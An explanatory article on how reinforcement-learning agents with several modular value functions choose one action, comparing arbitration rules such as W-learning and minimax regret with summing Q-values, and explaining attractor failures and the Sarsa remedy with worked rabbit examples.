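# How agents combine several learned value functions into one action, and how the combination fails

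## Several value functions and one choice of action

Action selection is the problem of choosing what to do next when several goals are active but only one action is possible. Prescott, Bryson and Seth define it as resolving conflicts between competing behavioural alternatives. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, opens with a zebra on the savannah that is short of food and water and in sight of a predator. Grazing, walking to the water hole and standing still would each serve one of its needs, but it can do only one of them at a time. An artificial agent faces the same problem if it has several learned value functions, each scoring the available actions for a different goal. Some rule has to turn those scores into one action, and that rule largely determines which goals the agent serves.

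The agent has to pursue these goals in parallel. An animal, for example, never finishes feeding or watching for predators, and time spent on one usually leaves less for the other. By contrast, a robot that has to fetch a cup and then wash it can finish the first job before starting the second.

Researchers in robotics and animal behaviour faced this problem before those in machine learning did. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) gives the example of a robot that hears a train while inspecting railway track and must get off the rails while keeping its balance. Brooks's solution, the subsumption architecture, stacks complete controllers in layers (avoid objects, wander, explore), runs them all at once and lets a higher layer override the output of a lower one. In *How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989), the choice of action emerges from modules that excite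 and inhibit one another. Tyrrell then compared Maes's model with several from the study of animal behaviour in one simulated environment, which required a lot of tuning parameters by hand. *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1997) proposed learning the parameters instead, and introduced W-learning, a rule under which the parts of an agent compete for control of each decision. Brooks calls the parts layers, Maes calls them competence modules, Tyrrell calls them systems and Humphrys calls them agents. Here, "module" means any such part of an agent, with its own goal and, if it learns, its own value function.

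### Reward, policy and Q-value

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by means of rewards. At each step the agent observes the state of its world, takes an action, receives a number called the reward (negative for a punishment) and arrives in a new state. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to do in every state. The aim is to find the policy that brings in the most reward over the long run, and that calls for some way of comparing a reward now with a reward later. The usual device is discounting. A reward that lies n steps in the future counts for only γⁿ of its face value, where γ, the discount factor, is a fixed number from 0 up to but not including 1. The quantity to maximise is then

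r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

When γ is 0, only the next reward matters. When γ is 0.6, as in Humphrys's experiments, a reward of 10 is worth 10 if it comes immediately, 6 if it comes one step later and 3.6 if it comes two steps later.

The Q-value Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward an agent will receive if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. An agent with accurate Q-values does not need to plan ahead, because it can choose the action with the highest Q-value in its current state.

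Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates these values by trial and error. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, the learner moves its old estimate part of the way towards what it has just experienced:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) ]

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and the maximum is taken over all actions b available in the new state. Watkins gave the example of an animal that comes upon a waterhole. Suppose that drinking brings a reward of 10, that no other reward follows, and that γ is 0.6. At first only drinking gains a high value. The next time the animal passes through the neighbouring state, the value of the step towards the water rises towards 6, which is 0.6 times 10. On later visits, the value of the step before that rises towards 3.6. Value spreads backwards along the path without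 the animal ever storing a map. Watkins and Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge on the correct values if the learner keeps a separate table entry for every state and action, tries every action in every state without limit, and lowers α on a suitable schedule.

The maximum in the formula assumes that the learner will be free to take its own best action at the next step. This is harmless when the learner controls the agent by itself, but when it shares control with other learners the assumption is often false, and the values then come out too high.

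### Why designers split an agent into modules

In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) use a small task called Bunny World, which they adapted from work by Sprague and Ballard. A rabbit lives on a 5 × 5 grid with a wolf and one item of food. The rabbit can move north, south, east or west. When it eats the food, new food appears elsewhere, and when the wolf catches it, it reappears in a new place. The task never ends.

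A single learner has to distinguish every combination of positions for the rabbit, the wolf and the food, which makes 25 × 25 × 25 = 15,625 states. Simpkins and Isbell divide the job between two modules, FindFood and AvoidWolf. FindFood observes only the rabbit and the food, and receives a reward of 1 for eating and −0.1 for every step without food. AvoidWolf observes only the rabbit and the wolf, and receives −1 for being caught and 0.1 for every step survived. Each module has 25 × 25 = 625 states. With four actions per state, the single learner has to estimate 62,500 values, and the two modules together have to estimate 5,000. Adding a second wolf would multiply the single learner's states by 25, but would only require a third module with another 625 states.

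The saving limits what FindFood can represent. Its state does not include the wolf, so it cannot represent that the food is lying next to the wolf. The agent can handle such a case only through the way it combines the two modules.

Humphrys (1996), in a conference paper with the same title as the thesis, measured the benefit on a larger task. A simulated house robot had to put out fires, pick up dirt, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to its charging plug. The world had about 1.2 million states. Humphrys judged the robot by a global reward, a single score for the whole agent that was separate from the modules' own rewards. A single Q-learner averaged 6.285 points per 100 steps, and a hand-written program with a fixed order of priorities averaged 8.612. Five modules, with a sixth learner choosing which module's action to take, reached 13.641.

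A full table of values would not fit into the computer's memory, so the single learner in that comparison used small neural networks with ten hidden units each, and part of its deficit is surely due to the networks of the time. According to the thesis, nothing could beat ordinary Q-learning with full tables, unlimited experience and a world that meets the assumptions of the theory. The practical case for splitting the learner into modules is therefore that they need less memory and learn faster from limited experience. Modules that share a set of actions can also all update their values from the same step, whichever module chose the action.

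Modules also make rewards easier to write. A module's reward can be as simple as 1 for putting out a fire and 0 otherwise, while a global score that trades off five or six concerns has many loopholes. In *Action selection in a hypothetical house robot*, Humphrys describes a first version of the global score that gave the robot a full point for arriving at its plug. An automated search over the strengths of the modules then produced a robot that kept moving in and out of the plug, and averaged 29.590 points per 100 steps by doing so.

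Simpkins and Isbell also have a software engineering reason. They want programmers to be able to take a module that someone else wrote and trained for another agent and use it in their own agent without modification.

### Arbitration and fusion

Under arbitration, the agent selects one module and carries out that module's highest-valued action unchanged. It may select a different module at the next step. Under fusion, the agent merges the modules' values for each action, most simply by adding them, and takes the action with the best merged score. Roboticists make much the same distinction. *Action Integration with Attention Focusing for Interactive Robots* divides solutions into selective and combinative, with hybrids in between. The arbitrator is the rule or learned component that turns the modules' outputs into one action, so an agent that uses fusion also has an arbitrator.

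Tyrrell explains the difference with the analogy of a cabinet of ministers. A prime minister could ask which department has most at stake in a decision and choose the option that suits it best, or could hear what every minister thinks of every option and choose the one that does best overall. Only the second procedure reliably finds a compromise action, one that no module ranks first but that is acceptable to several. In one of his examples, an animal has a hazard to the north and food to the west. A mechanism that responds only to the hazard sends the animal south, directly away from it, while one that merges the two sets of preferences sends it west, which is safe enough and leads to the food.

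In Tyrrell's simulations, the best mechanism merged the modules' preferences by passing them all down to the level of individual actions. It achieved an average fitness of 8.31 over 6,600 runs, while a comparable hierarchy that chose one module at the top scored 6.11. The first version of the merging mechanism, which added up all the contributions, scored zero because movements collected small contributions from so many sources that the animal almost never mated. Tyrrell had to change the combination rule so that these contributions added up to less, and to lower the scores of actions whose benefits were distant or uncertain. The result shows that hand-tuned merging can beat hand-tuned selection of a single module in one simulated habitat, but it is weak evidence about learned values.

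Fusion also requires more of the modules than arbitration does. In arbitration, a module only has to propose one action, perhaps with a number for the strength of the proposal. In fusion, it has to score every action, including those it would never choose, and Humphrys points out that this is practical only if all the modules share the same set of actions. Merging values is different from merging the actions themselves, which makes sense for two proposed wheel speeds, because they can be averaged, but not for "eat" and "run away".

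### A rabbit with three modules

A small invented example makes the rules easier to compare. A rabbit has three modules, Food, Safety and Rest, and in its present state, with a wolf some way off, it can do one of four things. It can forage in the long grass, where the food is best and the wolf is nearest. It can flee. It can shelter in a thicket, which is restful but hides the wolf from view. Or it can graze on the short grass where it is, eating modestly and keeping an eye on the wolf. The modules have learned these Q-values:

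| Module | Forage | Flee | Shelter | Graze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 10 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Safety | −1 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Rest | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |

Forage has the highest value for the Food module, flee for Safety, and shelter for Rest. Graze ranks second for all three. The table describes a single state, and all three rows might change if the wolf came closer.

A value gap is the difference between a module's Q-values for two actions in the same state. Food's gap between forage and graze is 3, Safety's gap between flee and graze is 2, and Rest's gap between shelter and graze is 1. Nothing in the way the modules learned justifies concluding from these gaps that grazing would be a greater loss for Food than for Safety or Rest.

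Suppose the designer of Safety had made all its rewards ten times larger. A Q-value is a discounted sum of rewards, so every Q-value would also be ten times larger, and Safety's row would read −10, 80, 30, 60. Flee would still have the highest value and forage the lowest. If Safety alone controlled the rabbit, the rabbit would behave exactly as before. Humphrys proves this in general and likens the scaling to changing the "unit of measurement" of the rewards.

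Adding a constant bonus to the reward doesn't change the ranking of actions either. If the designer of Rest added 2 to its reward at every step, in a task that never ends, each Q-value would rise by 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + …, which is 2/(1 − γ), or 5 when γ is 0.6. The row would become 8, 7, 11, 10, and shelter would still have the highest value. In general, if c is positive and d is any constant, then cQ(s, a) + d is greater than cQ(s, b) + d exactly when Q(s, a) is greater than Q(s, b).

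Even after these changes, food's gap between forage and graze is the same size as its gap between graze and shelter. But comparisons across rows have no fixed meaning, because safety's gap between flee and graze is 2 in one unit and 20 in another, and how safety behaves on its own doesn't show which unit is right.

Humphrys shows that a module with only two possible rewards, one for a good event and a lower one for everything else, learns the same policy whatever the two numbers are. Rewards of 10 and 0 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 10 and 9, but make the value gaps ten times as large. With three or more different rewards, their relative sizes affect the policy, but multiplying them all by the same positive number does not.

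An agent with only one learner can ignore the scale of its Q-values, since it uses them only to find the best action. Humphrys argued for using Q-values in action selection because they also show how much a module stands to lose if the agent does something else. This information is useful for choosing between modules, but each designer picks the units separately. Simpkins and Isbell imagine a programmer who writes a FindFood module and borrows an AvoidWolf module from a colleague whose rewards are several times larger. Each module passes any test its own author could run on it, and the mismatch appears only when both modules control the same rabbit.

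## Handing each decision to a single module

An agent that uses arbitration needs a rule for picking the module to obey. Humphrys compared several that use only numbers the modules have already learned, so the agent needs no global reward while it is running. (Hierarchical Q-learning, which gave the house robot its sixth learner, trains that learner on the global reward.)

### Obeying the highest Q-value

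The most direct rule finds the module with the highest Q-value and takes that module's best action. In the rabbit's table the best values are 10 for Food, 8 for Safety and 6 for Rest, so the rabbit forages. The rule needs no extra learning, but it ignores the other two modules' values for foraging. The rabbit would still forage if Safety's value for it fell from −1 to −1,000.

Humphrys, in *W=Q (Maximize the Best Happiness)*, shows the weakness with two modules, two actions and two states:

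| Module | State 1, action 1 | State 1, action 2 | State 2, action 1 | State 2, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 |

In state 1 the highest value is A's 1.1 for action 1, so the agent takes that action, which is worth nothing to B. Action 2 would have been worth only 0.1 less to A and 0.9 more to B. Researchers in animal behaviour call small diversions like this opportunism, as when an animal on its way to water stops to eat from a bush beside the path.

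No single multiplier on B's rewards fixes this in both states. In state 1, B's 0.9 beats A's 1.1 only if the multiplier is above 1.22. In state 2 the roles are reversed, so B should be diverted, and A's 0.9 beats B's 1.1 only if the multiplier is below 0.82. Raising B's rewards to fix state 1 therefore makes state 2 worse. Humphrys expects such pairs of states to be typical, because a module that gains from a diversion in one state will have to be diverted itself in another. The rule fails because it compares the modules' best values, while the case for a diversion depends on the gaps between each module's values for different actions.

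### W-learning

A module's regret is the value gap between its favourite action and the action the agent actually takes. These are the rabbit's regrets:

| Module | Forage | Flee | Shelter | Graze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Safety | 9 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Rest | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

W-learning tries to give each state to the module that would lose most by not getting its way. Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, did not assume that a module can score the actions other modules propose, so under this rule each module has to learn from experience how much it loses. Module i keeps one number for each state, its weight Wᵢ(s). The module with the highest weight is the leader for that state, and the agent carries out the leader's favourite action. Every other module then updates its weight:

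Wᵢ(s) ← (1 − α) Wᵢ(s) + α [ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − ( rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, b) ) ]

Here aᵢ is the action module i proposed, rᵢ is the reward it received when the agent took the leader's proposed action, and s′ is the state that followed. The first term in the square brackets is the module's estimate of the value of its own action. The second is the reward it received plus the discounted value of its best action in the new state. If the leader stays the same, the weight settles at the average regret that the leader's action causes module i.

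Suppose all the rabbit's weights start at zero or slightly below, and Food's happens to be the highest. The rabbit forages, and Safety's weight rises towards 9 and Rest's towards 3. Safety takes the lead, so the rabbit flees. Food's weight now rises towards 8 and Rest's towards 4. Once Safety's weight is near 9, neither overtakes it, so Safety keeps control of the state.

The leader's weight stays fixed so that each state can settle on one leader. The agent takes the leader's proposed action, so on average the leader's return matches its estimate and the term in square brackets is zero. If the leader's weight were updated too, Safety's would fall from 9 until Food's overtook it. Food's would then fall while Safety's recovered, and the lead would keep switching. With the leader's weight fixed, each new leader must have a higher weight than the last. There are only finitely many average regrets,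 so the changes must eventually stop. Humphrys sketches this proof for a world with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, assuming that the average regrets are all different.

The drawback is that nothing corrects a leading module's weight if it is too high. Starting the weights at or below zero guards against a module leading because of a high initial weight, but Humphrys points out in *W-learning (Minimize the Worst Unhappiness)* that one unrepresentative sample can also put a module in the lead permanently. Humphrys's remedy is to pick the leader partly at random, favouring higher weights, and to reduce the randomness over time.

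A module's weight can also become negative when another module has senses that the first lacks, and so brings it rewards that it could not have found by itself. The first module then does better by losing, and in effect drops out of the competition for that state.

The weights understate how much a module loses when it is repeatedly overruled, because the update, like Q-learning's, is calculated as if the module will choose every action from the next step on.

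When no module wins everywhere, different modules control different states. In an example from the 1995 report, a robot has one module that always proposes going to the nest, with a weight of 9, and another that looks for food. The food module's weight is 10 when the robot is empty-handed and 5 when it is carrying something. The robot therefore goes out, finds food and takes it home, although neither module has the goal of bringing food home.

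### Negotiated W-learning

If all the modules share one set of actions, each already has a Q-value for whatever the others propose. It can then calculate its regret on the spot, and has no weights to learn. Negotiated W-learning runs the whole competition inside a single time step:

1. Pick any module as leader, and set its weight to 0.
2. Give every other module a weight equal to its regret if the agent does what the leader proposes.
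3. If the highest of these weights exceeds the leader's, make that module the leader, let it keep its weight, and go back to step 2. Otherwise carry out the leader's action.

Suppose the rabbit starts with Rest as leader, proposing shelter. Food's regret is 6 and Safety's is 5, so Food takes over with a weight of 6. Food proposes foraging, which gives Safety a regret of 9 and Rest a regret of 3, so Safety takes over with a weight of 9. Safety proposes fleeing, which gives Food a regret of 8 and Rest a regret of 4. Neither exceeds 9, so the rabbit flees. It also flees if the loop starts with Food or Safety.

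With n modules, the loop ends after at most n + 1 rounds. Each new leader has a higher weight than the one before. Suppose a module loses the lead to a rival with a regret of 7 and later regains it. Its weight must now be above 7, but 7 is the largest regret its proposal causes any other module, so no module can overtake it again. At most, every module leads once and one leads a second time. Humphrys measured this in a run of about 40,000 steps with eight modules, which made the limit nine rounds. He found that 68% of the competitions took two rounds, 30% took three, and none took more than five. The average was 2.3.

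The winner can depend on which module starts as leader. In an example from the 1995 report, module 1 has a regret of 3 if module 2's action is taken, module 2 has a regret of 9 if module 3's action is taken, and all other regrets are zero. If module 2 starts as leader, module 1 overtakes it and wins. If module 3 starts, module 2 takes over with a weight of 9 and wins. Ordinary W-learning can also settle on either winner, depending on which module leads early on, but it then keeps that winner. The negotiated version draws a new starting leader at every step, so different modules may win on different visits to the same state.

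In the rabbit's case, the loop that started from Rest ended with a larger maximum regret than it began with. It went from shelter, where the largest regret was 6, to forage, where it was 9, and then to flee, where it was 8. Graze was never selected, because no module ranks it first. Humphrys, in *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)*, compares the process to a town meeting at which everyone but one person agrees. Satisfying that person may annoy somebody else even more, and the chain of complaints can lead anywhere.

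### Smallest worst regret

Once every module can score every action, the agent can look at the whole table of regrets. Humphrys concludes that it should then skip the negotiation, find the largest regret that each action causes any module, and take the action for which that figure is smallest:

choose the action a that minimises maxᵢ [ max Qᵢ(s, b) − Qᵢ(s, a) ]

The largest regrets are 9 for forage, 8 for flee, 6 for shelter and 3 for graze, so the rabbit grazes. This rule does not strictly hand the decision to one module, since it can choose a compromise action, but it keeps the W-learning principle that the module with the most to lose determines the choice. Even if the agent considered only the modules' favourite actions, it would choose shelter, whose largest regret is 6, over flee, the result of negotiation, whose largest regret is 8.

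Like W-learning, the rule ignores how many modules rank an action highest, so one module with a regret of 0.5 outweighs three with regrets of 0.3 each. It also differs from maximising the lowest raw Q-value, which could let a module with low values for every action decide the outcome. A module with large enough gaps between its Q-values can still get its highest-valued action every time.

Smallest worst regret has a defect that is easy to miss in a fixed table. Suppose the rabbit gains a fifth option, raiding the wolf's den, which the modules value at 17 for Food, −5 for Safety and 0 for Rest. Food's best value is now 17 instead of 10, so its regret for each of the old actions goes up by 7:

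| Regret | Forage | Flee | Shelter | Graze | Raid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 7 | 15 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| Safety | 9 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| Rest | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Largest | 9 | 15 | 13 | 10 | 13 |

The rabbit switches from grazing to foraging, though it does not raid the den. The rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an action the agent does not choose not change its choice among the others. The difference in value between forage and graze is the same as before in every module: forage is 3 higher in Food, while graze is 7 higher in Safety and 2 higher in Rest.

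Food now has more at stake, but only in an action that the rabbit will not take, so this is no reason to give Food more weight in choosing between foraging and grazing. In practice, a designer who adds an action to a robot may change its behaviour in places where it never uses that action. An error in a Q-value can have the same effect. If the 17 is a gross overestimate, the rabbit will not find out by following this rule, because it never goes to the den. The other rules do worse in this example, however, since obeying the highest Q-value and negotiated W-learning both send the rabbit into the den.

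### The house-robot experiment

Humphrys tested most of these rules on the simulated house robot described in *The House Robot problem*. The house was a 15 × 15 grid with inner walls and entrances that moved from run to run. The robot could sense the direction of nearby things but not their distance. The global reward was 5 points for putting out a fire, 1 for picking up dirt, and −1 for getting in the family's way, with smaller continuing penalties while a fire was burning or a stranger was out of sight.

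For the new rules, Humphrys added three modules to the original five, with rewards for getting away from walls, following walls and identifying people. Each of the eight modules received a reward of either 0 or its strength, a number between 0 and 1, so changing the strength changed only the size of the module's regrets. A genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best of the previous generation, searched for the best eight strengths under each rule, using populations of about 60 over about 30 generations. It scored the candidates by the global reward.

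| Method | Points per 100 steps | Values to store |
|---|---|---|
| Single Q-learner | 6.285 | 10,800,000 |
| Hand-coded hierarchy | 8.612 | none |
| W-learning, weights for part of the state | 13.446 | 1,600 |
| Hierarchical Q-learning | 13.641 | 9,601,440 |
| W-learning, weights for the full state | 14.871 | 9,601,440 |
| Highest Q-value | 15.313 | 1,440 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 | 1,440 |

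Neural networks replaced the tables when there were millions of values to store. The tests did not include minimizing the worst regret, so only argument supports that method.

The hand-coded program attended to people only when there was no fire, and to dirt only when there was neither fire nor people. Every multi-module method outperformed it by a wide margin, which is good evidence that interleaving goals works better in this house than following a fixed order of priority.

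The order among the other methods is harder to interpret. Both versions of W-learning scored below the rule that ignores regret, the opposite of what the argument from opportunism would lead us to expect. Humphrys suggests that the house hardly tests opportunism, because nearly all the modules' goals amount to moving towards or away from something. If two moves are almost equally good for one module, they probably point in similar directions, so they are almost equally good for the other module too. The 0 in the two-action case then becomes something like 0.8, and ignoring the second module loses little.

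The two learned versions also had handicaps. In the first, each module's weight depended only on the part of the state that the module could sense. The fire module, for example, had to use the same weight whenever it detected smoke in a given direction, whether or not the dirt module was about to move the robot the other way. The second version used the full state, but it learned its weights while winners were chosen at random, so each weight reflected the module's average loss under all the other modules instead of its loss under the actual leader. Negotiated W-learning calculates the regrets exactly and had neither problem. Its lead over the other two versions suggests that accurate regrets matter a good deal. Because plain Q-values came second, Humphrys left open whether regrets or plain Q-values are the better basis for choosing.

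The tuning also limits what can be concluded from the scores. Each score comes from the best set of strengths found by searching up to 1,800 candidates, and the search used the same global reward that later ranked the methods. Hierarchical Q-learning had five modules and no strengths to tune. The results therefore show how well each rule can do when the designer can already measure success and has the resources to try many settings. They provide little evidence about how the rules would perform with the borrowed, unmodified modules that Simpkins and Isbell have in mind.

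The tuned strengths differed between arbitration methods, so they don't measure what matters in the house. The fire module's strength was 1.00 under the highest-Q-value rule and 0.34 under negotiated W-learning, while the strength of the module for avoiding the family was 0.08 under the first and 0.74 under the second. Strengths that suit one method may be quite wrong for another. All of these results come from one simulated world, with a single score for each method and no measure of how much that score would vary if the search were run again.

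### W-learning with deep networks

Tables of weights are impractical when the state is an image or a long list of measurements. *Deep W-Networks* (Hribar, Hackett and Dusparic, 2022) instead gives each module two neural networks, one that outputs its Q-values and one that outputs its weight for the current state. A module's weight network trains only on steps when another module was in control, and it starts training after the Q-network has trained for a while. The agent occasionally picks a module at random, so that a module doesn't stay in control just because its weight started high.

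They tried the method on two standard test problems. In the first, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb out. One module penalises time, another penalises accelerating backwards, and the third penalises accelerating forwards. The combined agent needed about as many steps as a single network trained on the sum of the three rewards. The module that penalises accelerating backwards was in control about three times as often as the other two together.

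In the second problem, a submarine looks for treasure that is worth more the deeper it lies. One module is rewarded for treasure and the other for speed. The method did slightly worse than the single network when everything trained together from the start. It did better when the two modules first trained separately for half of the 5,000 episodes, which fits Humphrys's advice to learn Q-values before weights.

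*Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimisation in Autonomous Systems* (Rosero, Cardozo and Dusparic, 2024) applied Deep W-Networks to a web server that can switch between 42 configurations. One module minimised response time and the other minimised a cost the experimenters assigned to each configuration. Over the last hundred steps, Deep W-Networks had an average response time of 0.236 and an average cost of 0.168, compared with 0.248 and 0.139 for a single network trained on the combined reward. The server kept switching configurations as control passed between the modules, and the variation was much larger than either difference. A simple trial-and-error rule that settled on one configuration had the lowest cost, 0.119, with a response time of 0.252. If the two averages are added, Deep W-Networks ranks last of the three.

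The least favourable results come from Shabadi and Mallik (2026), in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*. In their main task a robot feeds eight wandering cats, each of which leaves if it waits too long, and the score is the number of requests met minus the number missed. Each cat has its own module. Under their own method a module learns a bid along with its action, and the highest bidder controls the robot for the next five steps. Bids carry a penalty in proportion to their size, because without one every module learned to overbid. They also used two Atari games, treating each enemy ship as a separate goal. These are average scores over ten runs:

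| Method | Cat feeding | Assault | Air-Raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, every bidder pays | 72.52 | 576.64 | 3870.45 |
| Auction, only the winner pays | 49.44 | 556.05 | 3902.55 |
| Best single learner | 51.78 | 358.60 | 3549.33 |
| Deep W-Networks | −10.27 | 310.80 | 2438.38 |

Shabadi and Mallik warn that these scores do not prove that the design of Deep W-Networks is the cause, because its modules also used a different learning algorithm from the bidding modules. In Assault, most bids were zero, which left control close to random, so the gain there may come from splitting up the task rather than from the auction.

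A more basic reason for caution is that the weight update Hribar and colleagues print differs from Humphrys's in one term. Humphrys starts from the Q-value of the action the losing module proposed, whereas they start from the Q-value of the action the agent took. That Q-value is the module's prediction of the reward and future value that follow, so subtracting them leaves only the module's prediction error. If the module's Q-values are accurate, this error averages zero, however much the module has lost. With the rabbit foraging, Safety's weight would move toward −1 − (−1) = 0 instead of 9.

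Rosero and colleagues print the same formula. Shabadi and Mallik, who took their implementation from that project's code, describe the weight as a forecast of the prediction error with its sign reversed. If the code matches the printed formula, the deep-network experiments have tested a rule that assigns control according to prediction error, and Humphrys's rule has not yet been properly tested at this scale.

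The auction shares one weakness with W-learning and smallest worst regret. Shabadi and Mallik note that if the most urgent cat is alone in one corner and all the others are in the opposite corner, the robot may go to the single cat even when feeding the group would earn more total reward.

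## Adding the modules' values together

The rules in the previous section settle each decision on a single figure, such as the highest Q-value or the largest regret. The sum rule uses the whole table. It adds up the modules' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total:

choose the action a that maximises Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

The rabbit's totals are 10 − 1 + 3 = 12 for forage, 2 + 8 + 2 = 12 for flee, 4 + 3 + 6 = 13 for shelter and 7 + 6 + 5 = 18 for graze. The rabbit grazes because graze has the highest total, having scored fairly well in every row.

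Humphrys calls this rule Maximize Collective Happiness and notes that economists know it as the utilitarian welfare function. Russell and Zimdars based an agent design on it in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003). Each module learns from its own reward and passes a Q-value for every action to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the largest sum. Sprague and Ballard published an equivalent design, GM-Sarsa, in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)* (2003). GM stands for "greatest mass", another name for the sum rule.

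The action with the largest total also has the smallest total regret. The modules' best values add up to 10 + 8 + 6 = 24, and each action's total falls short of 24 by the sum of its regrets: 12 for forage, 12 for flee, 11 for shelter and 6 for graze. The sum rule therefore counts every module's regret, while smallest worst regret counts only the largest. The sum rule also passes the test that smallest worst regret failed. Raiding the wolf's den, with values of 17, −5 and 0, adds a fifth total of 12 but doesn't change the other four, so the rabbit still grazes. This holds for a fixed table, but if the rabbit could also raid the den later, learning might raise the values of other actions that keep the den within reach.

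If the global reward is the sum of the modules' rewards and all the modules discount at the same rate, then under any given policy the agent's total future reward is the sum of the modules' future rewards. Adding the modules' Q-values is therefore exact, provided that they all describe the same policy and that the designer has written the rewards in comparable units. Modules that learn separately by Q-learning do not meet the first condition, because their Q-values describe different policies.

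### Why separately learned values add up to too much

A module's Q-value under Q-learning is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of its own best action in the next state. Writing E for the average over everything that might happen next,

Qⱼ(s, a) = E[ rⱼ + γ max Qⱼ(s′, b) ]

Adding this up over the modules, with r for the sum of their rewards, gives

Σⱼ Qⱼ(s, a) = E[ r + γ Σⱼ max Qⱼ(s′, b) ]

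Each module's maximum may belong to a different action b. The agent can take only one of them, so the most that the next state can offer it on these figures is max Σⱼ Qⱼ(s′, b), the best total for a single action. No single action can give any module more than that module's own best value, and so

Σⱼ max Qⱼ(s′, b) ≥ max Σⱼ Qⱼ(s′, b)

If the rabbit's next state has the same table as its current one, the left side is 24 and the right side is 18. The difference, 6, is the smallest total regret that any action causes. It is zero when the same action is best for every module, and it grows as the modules' best actions diverge. The summed values are therefore too high in exactly the states where no single action is best for every module.

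*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) calls this way of learning egocentric planning and describes a failure that follows from it. Suppose an agent stands between two goals worth 1 each, with one module for each goal, and the episode ends when it reaches either one. It can go to goal 1, go to goal 2 or wait. Going to goal 1 is worth 1 to the first module and 0 to the second, a total of 1, and going to goal 2 also totals 1. Waiting earns nothing immediately, but with a discount factor of 0.9 each module's Q-value for waiting is 0.9, the value of going to its own goal one step later. Waiting therefore totals 1.8, so the agent waits. The state and the values are the same on the next step, so the agent keeps waiting and never earns anything.

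Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. In an attractor the best total for any available action is lower than the discounted sum of the modules' separate best values:

max Σⱼ Qⱼ(s, a) < γ Σⱼ max Qⱼ(s, a)

The right side is the total for an action that earns nothing and leaves the agent where it is. The rabbit's state satisfies the inequality when γ is above 18/24, or 0.75. If the rabbit could sit still for no reward, and its table were the same at every discount factor, sitting still would total 21.6 at a discount factor of 0.9, which is more than grazing, and 14.4 at 0.6, which is less.

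Like Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally good meals, the agent never reaches either goal, but it gets stuck because waiting has the highest total, not because the goals are tied. Breaking ties at random therefore doesn't help. With two goals and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent keeps waiting unless one goal is worth more than nine times the other. More training doesn't help either, because each module's 0.9 is already a correct estimate of the reward it could get if it took control on the next step. The error is in adding the two estimates when only one module can take control.

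An agent can also get stuck even if it has no action for waiting. In one of Laroche and colleagues' examples, it stands next to a wall with three fruits around it, each two steps away in a different direction. A move towards one fruit takes it further from the other two. With a discount factor of 0.9, that move totals 0.9 + 2 × 0.729 = 2.358, while walking into the wall and staying in place totals 3 × 0.81 = 2.43, so the agent walks into the wall for ever. In the first version of the paper, Laroche and colleagues add a case with no wall. A player in a 2 × 2 square with eight fruits around it prefers moving to another cell of the square (6.50) to eating one of the fruits beside it (6.21). It faces the same choice in the new cell, so it keeps moving and never eats.

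A task has no attractors if no action is ever worse for a module than losing a turn, because waiting then has no advantage. Laroche and colleagues suggest that scheduling work on several jobs can have this property. Navigation does not, because a step towards one goal is often a step away from another. For tasks in which every move can be undone and no reward is negative, Laroche and colleagues prove that a discount factor of at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions, rules out attractors. With four directions to move in, this limit is 1/3, and at that discount factor a reward four steps away counts for about one eightieth of its value.

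### Learning the value of what the agent will actually do

The other remedy is to change what the modules learn. Sarsa, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, is a close relative of Q-learning that replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent really takes next:

Qⱼ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qⱼ(s, a) + α [ rⱼ + γ Qⱼ(s′, a′) ]

Here a′ is the action the arbitrator chooses in the new state, and it is the same for every module. This is called on-policy learning because it evaluates the policy the agent is following.

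In the two-goal case, suppose both modules start with the mistaken value of 0.9 for waiting, and take α as 1 for simplicity. The agent waits, and its next action is to wait again, so each module's value for waiting falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The total drops from 1.8 to 1.62, then to 1.458, and after six updates it is 0.957, below the 1 available from either goal. The agent then goes to one of the goals, say goal 1. If it ever tries waiting again, the values for waiting settle at 0.9 for the first module and 0 for the second. Their sum, 0.9, is the true value of reaching goal 1 one step late.

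Russell and Zimdars showed that modules learning by Sarsa under the sum rule reach a globally optimal policy, and that modules learning by Q-learning generally do not. When the next action a′ is the one with the highest total value, adding all the modules' Sarsa updates gives the target r + γ max Σⱼ Qⱼ(s′, b), which is the target a single Q-learner would use for the whole task. The sum of the modules' values therefore changes exactly as that learner's values would, so the same guarantee of reaching an optimal policy applies.

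The result holds only if the modules' rewards add up to the global reward and the modules share one discount factor. In plain Sarsa, a′ is sometimes a random exploratory action, so exploration must fade away for the values to become optimal. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Russell and Zimdars's update as using the action with the highest total value instead, which removes the effect of random actions. Laroche and colleagues state the theorem with the further condition that every module observes the full state.

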